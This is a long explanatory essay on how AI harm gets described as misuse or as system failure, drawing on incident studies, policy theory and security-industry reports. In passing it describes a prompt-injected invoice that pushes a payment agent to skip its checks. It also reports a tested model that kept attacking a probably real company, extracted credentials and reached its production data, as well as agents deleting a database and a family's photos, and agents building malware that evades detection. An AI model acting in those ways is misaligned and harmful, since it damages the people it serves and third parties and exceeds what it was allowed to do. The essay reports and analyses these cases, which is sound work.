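# AI harm described as misuse: who describes it so, who pays, and what gets fixed

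## Misuse, failure and other accounts of AI harm

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in some harm, such as a theft, a car crash or a wrongful arrest, one common explanation is misuse. In this account, a person who used or attacked the system caused the harm, and the system itself was sound. The main alternative is system failure, meaning that the software made an error, broke down, treated one group of people worse than another, or did something nobody wanted. The explanation that companies, insurers, courts and lawmakers accept affects what gets fixed and who pays, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

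In an invented example, a furniture wholesaler buys an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to read messages and act on them) and puts it in charge of supplier invoices. An email that seems to come from the firm's timber supplier arrives with a $48,000 invoice and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent matches the name, finds the amount plausible and pays. The supplier never sent the invoice, and the wholesaler loses the money.

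More facts come out the following week. A clerk in accounts was supposed to check every change of bank details, but stopped after two weeks because the agent had always been right. The agent's vendor had let it change bank details on the basis of a single email. The wholesaler had bought the agent after a very short trial because its two biggest competitors already paid their suppliers the same day. These facts support at least four descriptions of what happened.

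| Description | Who takes the blame | Repair that follows | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime | The fraudster | A police report, email filters, software that detects attacks | The wholesaler, or its insurer if the policy covers the payment |
| An operator's mistake | The clerk | Retraining, a stricter sign-off rule | The wholesaler, and perhaps the clerk, who may lose the job |
| A design fault | The vendor | An agent that cannot change bank details without confirmation by another route | The vendor, through a refund, a settlement or damages |
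| Competitive pressure | Nobody in particular | A minimum standard for every payment agent on the market | The wholesaler for this loss, the whole trade for the standard |

The last column is a guess about who would usually bear the loss, since contracts and local law could change that. Still, the firm that sold the agent bears the loss only in the design-fault row. The repairs are compatible, and a sensible wholesaler would want several of them.

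### Misuse, attack and failure

The developer builds the AI model, the deployer offers it in a product or service, and the user uses that product or service. In the invoice story, the developer is whichever laboratory trained the language model, the deployer is the vendor, the user is the wholesaler, and the fraudster is none of these.

Misuse means using an AI system, against the developer's intentions, to do harm or in a way that breaks its rules. In an attack, someone makes the system itself misbehave, often from outside. The false invoice is hard to classify. If the email only contained false claims, it was an old kind of fraud that also works on human clerks. If it also contained hidden text telling the agent to skip its checks, it exploited a weakness of language models, which can wrongly treat material they are reading as instructions. The misuse account usually covers both cases,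 because in both someone outside the system is to blame.

System failure is harm from the system's own error, malfunction, bias or unwanted behaviour, without an attacker or a rule-breaking user. On this definition the invoice payment is not a system failure, however carelessly the vendor designed the agent, because a fraudster was involved. Cases that combine poor design with an attacker or a rule-breaking user therefore count as misuse before anyone has examined the design.

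A finer set of categories helps. Mia Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports about harm from AI. Hoffmann is a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and she came out with six mechanisms. In half of them somebody intends the harm:

- Harm by design: the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes belong here, and so do weapons.
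- AI misuse: a user turns a system to harm against the developers' intentions. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities with a voice generator from the company ElevenLabs.
- Attacks on AI systems: a cyberattack causes the system to do something harmful, or to fail to act.

In the other half nobody does:

- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output. An algorithm in Arkansas that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, and neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit made them look.
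- Failures of human oversight: a person and a machine work as a team, and the team fails, typically because the person does not catch or overrule a bad output.
- Integration harm: a system works as its makers intended, in a setting where that does damage. Starbucks used a scheduling tool that matched staff to predicted customers, and its workers got erratic hours and unstable incomes.

Hoffmann's category of misuse is narrower than the definition above. She leaves out rule-breaking without malice, such as a student who has a chatbot do the homework. She also puts oversight failures in a different half of the scheme from misuse, so the wholesaler's clerk and the wholesaler's fraudster end up far apart. (Misuse was not the commonest mechanism in her sample; AI failure was.)

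Hoffmann warns that the split between intended and unintended harm is a simplification, because intent is a matter of degree. Some harms are unforeseeable and some are plainly deliberate, but many fall between, where a developer or deployer neglected to think about the effects or showed "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". To classify these cases with confidence, a researcher would need to know what the firm knew and how it decided, which firms seldom publish. Hoffmann therefore treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless she has evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable rule for a researcher, though it gives firms the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a criminal abused an ordinary model or used one built for crime, although the culprit differs between the two cases.

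The categories are useful for choosing remedies. Hoffmann writes that security work can reduce misuse and attacks but does nothing about integration harm. Performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures, but they don't make an inattentive supervisor more attentive. She also observes, in an appendix, that people can aim a specific remedy at an attacker or malicious user, while unintended harm usually needs several remedies from several parties. Having a culprit gives people something definite to do, which explains much of the misuse account's appeal without assuming bad motives.

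### Misuse, accident and structure

An older classification uses broader categories. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found that people in the field mostly sorted dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents meant harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these categories left out a great deal and proposed a third, structure, which covers how a technology shapes the incentives and surroundings in which people act, and how those incentives shape the technology in turn.

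They object that both older headings cover only the last link of the causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that link, through ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for guilty individuals. The views differ on what would have to change to make the harm less likely. On the misuse view, it is a bad actor's motives, incentives or access. On the accident view, it is an engineer's care or competence. People who take the structural view suspect that replacing either person would leave the risk about the same. A more diligent clerk would have saved the wholesaler $48,000, but many other firms in the trade would still have bought a payment agent in a hurry.

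Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best evidence is the case of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first treated the death as an accident caused by the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better vision software would not have addressed these reasons for disabling the brake.

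There was also a human driver in the car. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* discusses the same crash and points out that a formal causal model can fit the facts with either the driver's failure to react or the computer's failure to brake as the cause. Both models are mathematically correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what drivers and computers ought to do, and more data about the crash won't settle which assumptions are right.

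The structural reading has a weakness of its own, which is that it can leave nobody at fault. Somebody did switch off the brake.

That problem comes up in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by the AI researcher David Krueger. ("X-risk" is existential risk, meaning danger to the survival of humanity.) Krueger expects most such danger to come from reckless or negligent deployment by people who do not want a disaster but accept some risk of one in exchange for a large personal benefit. Neither word fits this behavior, because "misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm and "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen it. Krueger argues that "accident" therefore absolves the people who developed and deployed the technology, when they should have known better.

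Most of the replies disputed what "accident" implies. John Wentworth said the word made him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. On the other side, Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are dropping the word because it sounds like an excuse.

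Rohin Shah countered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but worried that if he gave in to it, people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Rob Bensinger doubted that a harsher word such as "recklessness" would help, since researchers who don't feel reckless at work will assume that it means somebody else.

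A fair part of this disagreement is about connotations, as Byrnes said at the time, and nobody in the thread had evidence about how ordinary readers take the word. But Krueger clarified that he minded the two words less than their use as a pair that is supposed to cover everything, and Byrnes agreed that the pair does not cover all catastrophic risks. It leaves out negligence, which roughly describes the vendor's part in the invoice story. The vendor meant no harm but shipped an agent that would treat any email as genuine.

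Byrnes added that, in his impression, newcomers he talks to tend to assume the danger must be someone using AI for evil, even after he has told them many times that he means something else. This is only an anecdote, but if he is right, people are inclined toward the misuse account even without companies promoting it.

### How a cause assigns responsibility

Political science has a theory of why people fight so hard over such descriptions, from Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, first published in 1989). Stone sorted the causes that people offer for public problems into accidental, intentional, inadvertent and mechanical ones. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, describes accidental causes as fate and nature, with no one at fault, and intentional causes as people who knowingly did harm. It describes inadvertent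 causes as actions with results that nobody meant, and mechanical causes as things that humans design, program or train, which fits an AI agent fairly well. The fraudster is an intentional cause, the clerk an inadvertent one and the agent a mechanical one, and few people would call the payment accidental in Stone's sense.

Naming a cause also assigns responsibility, because it implies who had control. Calling the email the cause implies that the fraudster could have acted differently and that the others had no reason to. Calling the agent's permissions the cause implies the same about the vendor. Stone later described political conflicts over causal stories as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement, 2015, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*). Such stories also identify victims and give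 certain people standing as "fixers". The fixers are police and security firms if the payment was a crime, or engineers and perhaps a regulator if it was a design fault. Advice on the LSE blog (2018) told people who write about policy for a living to build a plot that establishes cause and effect, because that makes blame possible and blame makes way for a solution.

*Mutual entailment between causation and responsibility* distinguishes blame for what has happened from duties about what comes next. The two can fall on different parties. In *The Food Warden*, participants considered a synthetic-biology product and a scenario in which children fell ill from meat. Most blamed the retailer that had delivered the meat rather than the product's developers, although they had given the retailer only a limited share of the duty to prevent harm. One proposed explanation is that people notice the nearest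 cause first, while earlier causes often matter more for prevention. If the same is true of AI, people will focus on the fraudster and the clerk even when the vendor could make the most useful fix.

*Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* reports an experiment with roughly 1,580 Americans on whether stories about the cost and complexity of health care shift blame. Those who read an account that stressed unaffordability blamed patients less than a control group did, with an average score of 2.05 against 2.33. The dominant story about health care made no significant difference to how much people blamed patients, perhaps because they had already heard it. Accounts of cause can therefore shift blame by modest amounts.

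Whether blame shapes policy is less certain. *Measles, Media and Memory* (Conis and Hoenicke, 2021) follows the coverage of measles in two Californian newspapers over five decades. In the 1960s journalists treated the disease as an act of nature that a vaccine could now prevent. Later they blamed an uninformed public and governments that cut budgets, and by the 2010s they blamed individuals who spread or believed misinformation. Yet federal involvement in vaccination grew. Blaming individuals does not have to produce policy aimed only at individuals, which is a reason for caution in predicting how describing AI harm as misuse will affect policy.

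### Three forms of the misuse account

People who attribute harm to misuse may be blaming any of three culprits, and evidence against one is not evidence against the others.

A criminal outsider, who has no relationship with the developer, sends a false invoice or breaks into a system. This form of the misuse account is the most morally compelling because there really is a wrongdoer. It leads to defences and prosecution, but it doesn't explain why the attack worked.

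AI harm is sometimes described as misuse by a customer who broke the developer's terms. Developers publish usage policies that list what people may not do with their models, and someone who generates malware or fake celebrity voices has usually broken one. The remedies are monitoring, refusals and closed accounts. Because developers write these policies, they have a say in what counts as misuse. A long enough list of prohibitions could turn many product faults into violations by the customer, and courts have had to ask how much wrong use a maker should have foreseen.

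A careless operator means no harm and perhaps breaks no rule beyond "check the output". Calling this misuse stretches the word, and Hoffmann's cases show why one should be wary of doing so. Drivers of partly automated cars do stop paying attention, but the American road-safety regulator concluded that manufacturers' design choices were at least partly to blame. It found many crashes in which the system had handed back control less than one second before impact, too late for the driver to do much. In another case, a testing company used voice recognition to detect stand-ins in an English test that immigrants to Britain took for their visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, yet they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government then cancelled visas. The reviewers could be called careless,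 but Hoffmann points to automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's output as more objective than it is. Reminding people to be careful is a weak remedy for that bias.

Each form has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a person's wrongdoing or carelessness was one cause among several, which is often true but claims little. The strong version is that the harm was purely misuse, meaning that the system was sound and no reasonable change to it would have made a difference. Few companies or public bodies state the strong version outright, but it is still worth testing, because a firm that talks only about the attacker gets much of the benefit of that claim without having to defend it.

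The strong claim will sometimes be close to right. Hoffmann notes that a model has no access to the intention behind a request, so a safeguard that stops it from writing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) will probably stop some honest emails too. With present methods, a system that nobody could misuse would often be barely useful. A developer who says that a determined criminal would have found a way to do the harm anyway may be right. That defence would be weaker for the wholesaler's vendor, because a confirmation call to the timber supplier costs almost nothing.

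## What incident records say about causes

Several groups have tried to count how often misuse and system failure cause AI harm. Their results differ widely, mostly because they sorted similar press reports by different rules.

Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from incidents that CSET had already annotated. Those incidents were not a random sample, and the AI Incident Database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023, so she tested the scheme on a new random sample of 200 incidents. Under CSET's framework, AI harm requires a direct link between the system's behavior and the damage at some point in the chain of events from deployment to outcome. Hoffmann could assign several mechanisms to one incident because a faulty model and an inattentive reviewer, for example, often occur together. Her counts therefore add up to more than 200.

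Most of the 200 incidents had unintentional causes. AI failure played a part in 89, which Hoffmann takes as a sign that firms keep deploying AI for jobs it cannot yet do reliably. She attributed some incidents to misuse or to harm by design, but in 48 others she could not tell which it was.

Some of that majority comes from the sorting rules. AI failure is a broad category, and Hoffmann gave firms the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. A coder who treated reckless disregard of an obvious danger as a kind of intent would reclassify some of these cases as harm by design, because the reckless party is the developer or the deployer. A stricter rule would therefore add little support for the view that AI harm is misuse.

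### Larger and newer counts

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classifies 43% of AI incidents (3,828 of 9,001) under malicious actors and misuse, and 13% under the failures and limitations of AI systems. The incidents date from January 2016 to early September 2026 and come from the AI Incident Database, a similar collection called AIAAIC, and an OECD monitor that gathers news reports automatically. The total was reached after merging duplicates and discarding news stories in which no harm had occurred. A language model sorted the incidents, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on a check of 100.

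The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which also relies on a language model, covers only the AI Incident Database. An older version of its dashboard put 35% of incidents under malicious actors and 22% under system failures. The current version still ranks malicious actors above system failures, and the Initiative reports that about half of all incidents were intentional.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, manually reviewed 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them. The most common purely technical fault was hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, and it contributed to 56 incidents.

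| Count | Incidents | Labels for each incident | Misuse | System failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 at random, all kinds of AI | Several | 48 that could be misuse or harm by design, plus confirmed cases | 89 |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | Several | 198 | 56 for hallucination, 118 for all development and evaluation faults |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, older dashboard | AI Incident Database | One | 35% | 22% |
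| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 from three collections | One | 43% | 13% |

The 13% in the last row is not comparable with Hoffmann's 89, because Allmendinger and colleagues gave each incident exactly one of 24 risk types. They put biased decisions under discrimination and a chatbot's false statements under misinformation, though Hoffmann would call most of these AI failures. That left the failure heading mainly with incidents such as cars crashing, robots moving clumsily and agents deleting files.

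Their first rule for borderline cases is to ask who drove the event. If a person deliberately used AI to do harm, the incident is misuse, whatever state the system was in. The rule works for sorting thousands of reports, but the wholesaler's $48,000 would probably be recorded as fraud, with no mention of the vendor's part in it.

The recorded cause of an incident can depend heavily on the classification scheme, as a 2026 case shows. Hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, then took over the accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues coded this as a security vulnerability, which they group under system failures in part of their analysis. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly summary by an editor of the AI Incident Database, put the same incident under "Agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". Both labels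 are defensible, because hackers carried out the attack and the assistant would hand over an account if asked in the right way.

More seriously, the records often don't identify the AI system at all. They list no provider or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. When Allmendinger and colleagues examined the 1,901 incidents they could match to the filings of companies registered with the American securities regulator, the share of misuse fell from 43% to 8%, while the share of system failures rose from 13% to 30%. Some of this is an artefact, since scammers seldom leave a record of which voice generator they used. But for much of the recorded misuse, nobody knows which system was involved, so nobody can test the claim that it was sound, and the victims have no obvious firm to pursue.

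### The effect of image and voice generators

Misuse makes up a growing share of incidents, at least of those the press reports, and image, video and voice generators seem to be the main reason. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the proportion of incidents caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Incidents involving systems that generate images, video or voices rose steeply from 2022 and now account for around half of those reported. On the older dashboard, malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents in 2025, compared with 35% over the whole period.

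Booth (2026), in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, describes the same change by type of system. Before 2023, self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often. Since then, deepfake video (realistic fake footage, usually of a real person) has outnumbered all three combined.

The breakdown by output in Li and colleagues is the best evidence that generators matter, and that the press has not simply become more interested in malicious actors. Malicious use was the most common cause for image, audio and video systems, and hallucination was prominent for text systems. Li and colleagues also contrast their results with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious.

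Most of this misuse is familiar deception that AI makes more convincing. Criminals imitate a chief executive to get a payment approved, or put a trusted doctor's face on an advertisement for a useless cream. Of the 426 malicious incidents on the older MIT dashboard, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and fewer than 100 involved cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation or surveillance. In such cases the AI system typically did what its user asked, and the people harmed had never used it.

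A falling share of failures doesn't mean fewer failures, and AI agents are producing new ones. In the spring of 2026 Atherton noted a cluster of them. An agent in the coding tool Cursor reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on a test environment, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. The same batch of incidents included seven such workflow failures, five cases of hostile or unauthorised use of AI in cybersecurity, and 22 synthetic-media scams.

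### What press reports leave out

Nearly all the incidents in these collections came from the news. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that grab attention or fit a current debate, and suspects it has too much misuse of generative AI relative to integration harm (damage a working system does in its setting). Li and colleagues make a similar point about deepfakes, which the public understands easily. They add that problems in design and development may be under-reported, partly because firms have no duty to publish what they find in testing. Both biases inflate the recorded share of misuse, but at least one other bias lowers it, because students and employees who use AI against the rules have good reason to hide it.

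Editors also affect the totals by where they look. In the summer of 2026, Atherton noticed reports of fake political videos in Kosovo and searched back through the local press for earlier ones. Of the 25 incidents of political influence in that quarter's batch, 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton says that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs in a country, and that the headings are editorial groupings. The search was worth doing because foreign media had mostly ignored these events, but a chart of the batch by cause would show a surge in political deception that came largely from Atherton's search.

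The OECD's monitor is bigger and noisier. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry from that week was a warning that advanced AI might cause a global collapse in asset prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which measures attention. Researchers who use such data usually acknowledge this. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, defines "prevalence" as frequency within the reports and makes no claim about how often children come to harm.

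Incident databases record discrete events, so slow and diffuse harm hardly appears in them. Hoffmann's examples of such harm are AI's energy consumption, the effect on education when students rely on AI too heavily, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the category for socioeconomic and environmental harm has never received more than three reports in a year, which surely understates how often people lose work or pay because of AI. Most harm of this kind involves no attacker, so a fuller record would probably contain a smaller share of misuse.

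### Frequency and severity

Someone who favours the misuse account could accept all of this and still object that counts are the wrong measure, because each entry counts once however much damage it describes. One entry in the summer 2026 batch describes scammers who used an AI image of a missing puppy to ask a couple in Florida for a vet's fee. Another describes Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Of these two, the system failure was far worse. But other entries describe misuse on a large scale. Booth cites an estimate that people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026.

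It is hard to weight incidents by severity consistently, though doing so would be the obvious fix. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated ten types of harm in each of the same ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample is tiny, but the low agreement suggests that the reports often lack the detail a careful rating needs.

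And no weighting can help with a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems fail 100 times a year and each failure costs $1 million. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance each year of a deliberate attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected yearly losses are:

- System failure: 100 × $1 million = $100 million
- Deliberate attack: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

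The attack accounts for ten times as much expected loss as the failures, but a database kept for ten years would probably hold 1,000 failures and would have a 99% chance of holding no attack of this kind. A government that set its priorities by counting entries would neglect the larger danger. This is the best argument for putting misuse first despite Hoffmann's figures, and it is correct within its limits.

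The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 0.1% figure. At 0.01% the two expected losses are equal, and below that the ordinary failures cost more. Incident records can't show which figure is right, because ten years without a trillion-dollar attack would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 26%. The figure has to come from other sources, such as tests of what models can do or judgements about who would want to carry out such an attack, and people who disagree about those will disagree about the conclusion.

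The same calculation applies to catastrophic losses that don't involve an attacker. If there is also a 0.1% yearly chance that a system failure costs $1 trillion, the expected yearly loss is $1.1 billion from failure and $1 billion from attack. Ranking misuse first again would require evidence that catastrophic misuse is more likely or more costly than catastrophic failure, and the mere possibility of a huge loss is not evidence of either.

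Recent entries suggest that AI can be directed at a serious target without a malicious person. Booth recounts that in November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack in which the attackers had used its Claude Code assistant. But a July 2026 case in the AI Incident Database involved no malicious user. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its model Claude Opus 4.7 against a fictional company whose web domain matched a real company's. The model reportedly extracted the real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and across four runs it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. The damage was tiny compared with a trillion dollars, but the model used skills that an attacker would want.

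## How security companies sell protection from attackers

Many published figures on AI-driven crime come from companies that sell protection against it. These companies see a lot of attacks, because their software runs on customers' computers and their staff investigate break-ins. They also earn more when customers worry about attackers, which is a reason to check what they counted.

### From a named adversary to a product

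Security marketing often moves from describing a danger to selling a product in four steps, and CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) contains all four. CrowdStrike is an American company whose main product, Falcon, monitors customers' computers for signs of a break-in.

1. Name an adversary. CrowdStrike gives each group of attackers a two-word name that ends in an animal: Panda for China, Bear for Russia, Spider for criminals. It named 24 new groups in 2025, which brought its total to 281.
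2. Count attacks. The headline figures include an 89% rise in a year in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". Another is an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes, meaning the time criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to the next.
3. Publish a report. CrowdStrike does this every year, with a press release that gives journalists fresh numbers.
4. Offer a tool. The report ends with advice, such as continuous threat hunting and AI agents to help analysts, and then several pages of products that do these things. One subscription offers intelligence on "281 adversaries", so the list of named groups is itself for sale.

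Security companies can do all this honestly, and one that has investigated real attacks may well know which product a customer should buy. But the format suits dangers that have an attacker and fixes that a customer can buy. A bug in another company's software appears mainly as something that attackers exploit and customers should patch.

### What the 89% counts

The 89% figure covers all attacks by groups that use AI, including attacks in which nobody found that AI was used. If a gang translates its emails with a chatbot in March, then breaks into a company in June by phoning the help desk and asking for a new password, both attacks count.

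The figure can also rise without any extra attacks, if more groups take up AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 gangs each carry out ten attacks a year, and that eight of them use AI in the first year and 15 in the second. Attacks by gangs that use AI then rise from 80 to 150, or by 88%, while the total stays at 200. CrowdStrike adds that most groups that took up AI attacked more often than in 2024, so counting more groups as AI users is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though this doesn't show that AI caused the rest.

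CrowdStrike's press release (2026) is less precise than its report. The headline, "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", presents AI as the cause of every attack counted. The release also gives 42% as the share of vulnerabilities exploited before public disclosure, but in the report 42% is the yearly increase in the number of such cases.

In the press release, CrowdStrike also links the shorter breakout time to AI. Its averages for 2021 to 2025 are 98, 84, 62, 48 and 29 minutes. The first drop came when ChatGPT had barely come out, so AI can explain at most part of the trend. In the same item, CrowdStrike mentions a data theft that began within four minutes, but it does not mention AI in its description of the case. According to its report, a caller persuaded an employee of an American law firm to share control of a computer through Microsoft's Quick Assist, then tried to copy files out.

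The rest of the report is more sober than the foreword. CrowdStrike judges that AI mostly improves methods attackers already had. Its main example of something new is LAMEHUG, Russian malware that gets commands from a language model while it runs, and the company's analysts saw no meaningful gain over ordinary malware.

### A ransomware figure that did not survive

The same way of counting later produced a much worse number. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to groups using AI. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the other two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

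The percentage comes from 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. To reach 2,272, Siegel and colleagues labelled eight gangs as AI users and counted every attack attributed to them, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub.

The 2,811 is stranger. The paper presents it as the total of recorded ransomware attacks, but it is exactly the number of attacks in 2024 by ten gangs in a later table:

2,272 (the eight gangs) + 340 (Play) + 199 (Medusa) = 2,811

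So eight of the ten gangs carried out 80.83% of all the attacks by the ten, and the figure doesn't measure ransomware in general. The later table describes all ten gangs as "AI-associated", and by that description the same data would have given 100%.

The evidence that the gangs used AI was thin too. For Akira, which accounted for 314 of the attacks, the paper cites a web page's forecast that the gang was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks were from 2024. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

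The paper is dated April 2025, and people repeated its number for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security trade site, that the number rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". Security researchers then read the paper's method and criticised it. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs and said the claim about them was both unsupported and untrue. Marcus Hutchins said he laughed at the paper's title and even harder at its methodology.

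MIT Sloan took the paper down late in 2025 and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point suggests that there was not yet a reliable way to measure AI use in ransomware, although the paper had already given a figure for it to two decimal places.

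This paper's closing advice also includes a product, automated AI-driven estimates of a company's cyber risk, and the supporting footnote links to Safe Security's own blog. Yet Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that many attacks exploit unpatched software, bad settings and stolen passwords. A company can fix all three without knowing whether the attacker used AI.

### Better evidence from 2026

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* objects to dismissing all talk of AI-driven attacks as marketing, a tempting response after this episode. Security professionals had complained for years that companies hide attacks, yet some of them then dismissed the threat reports that AI developers began to publish. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, advised security teams to concentrate on proven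 threats.

By mid-2026, the sceptics had stronger evidence to contend with. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the British security company Sophos, describes an attacker the company found in a customer's network that May. The attacker had set about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products, including those of Sophos and CrowdStrike. In days, the agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, which Sophos thinks would have taken weeks by hand. The attacker later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware.

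This is better evidence than a percentage, because Sophos had the attacker's files and could check what the AI did. The agents recorded near-universal success in their notes, but Sophos reports that its analysts did not think the evidence fully supported this. The analysts also found no AI inside the finished malware.

Sophos was also lucky, because the attacker had left the whole system on a machine that Sophos could examine. In many incidents AI help leaves no trace, and Sophos infers that the true rate is probably higher than any vendor can prove. That is plausible, and it is a reason not to be complacent. But without those traces nobody, including the companies that publish a figure, can state with confidence what percentage of attacks involve AI.

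Sophos sells the monitoring and investigation services that produced these cases, and its scheme for classifying AI threats fits that business. One half covers attackers who use AI, and the other covers attackers who target AI systems. Neither half covers an agent that deletes its owner's production database with no attacker involved, as one in the coding tool Cursor reportedly did. A security company can reasonably limit its scheme to attackers, but a customer who treated the scheme as a full list of AI dangers would prepare for only some of them.

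### A large loss with no attacker

The best-known example of what such lists omit is a faulty update that CrowdStrike itself sent to Falcon on Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of input when it had received only 20, so it read memory it should not have. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

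CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Parametrix, a company that insures against technology outages, estimated the direct loss to the largest American firms, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

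The CrowdStrike fault was in ordinary code, not an AI model, but it is still a useful comparison because nobody had attacked anything and no customer had broken a rule. A tally of attacks, adversaries or malware would not have included it. Only CrowdStrike could make the useful repairs, which were better tests and releasing updates to a few machines before sending them to all.

More protection of the same kind could even have made things worse, since every additional program with such deep access can also crash the computer. In the foreword to the 2026 report, CrowdStrike's chief executive argues that stopping breaches now requires "a single platform". Such a platform may well close the gaps between separate tools where attackers hide, but it also lets one bad update affect more systems.

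### Insecurity as a product defect

Three weeks after the outage, Jen Easterly told the Black Hat security conference, "We don't have a cybersecurity problem. We have a software quality problem." Easterly, who then ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American government's civilian cyber-defence agency, said a multibillion-dollar security industry exists because of how technology vendors had behaved for decades (ExecutiveGov, 2024).

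Digital Watch's *CISA head criticises tech vendors for insecure software, calls for greater accountability* reports a September 2024 speech by the head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, at a conference run by the security company Mandiant. She wanted people to say "product defects" instead of "software vulnerabilities". The word "defect" draws attention to the manufacturer rather than the criminal who exploits the flaw. She also asked the audience to stop "glamorizing" gangs with poetic names. Slashdot's *CISA Boss* lists her alternatives, "Scrawny Nuisance" and "Evil Ferret".

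Easterly makes this argument most fully in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, which compares software with cars before seat belts. Americans once blamed road deaths on bad drivers, and only later accepted that unsafe design caused many of them. She argues that software companies have similarly misled people into blaming users who fail to install updates. Her best evidence is a 2007 list of 13 preventable, "unforgivable" software defects by the research organisation MITRE. Ten of them were still among MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses in 2024.

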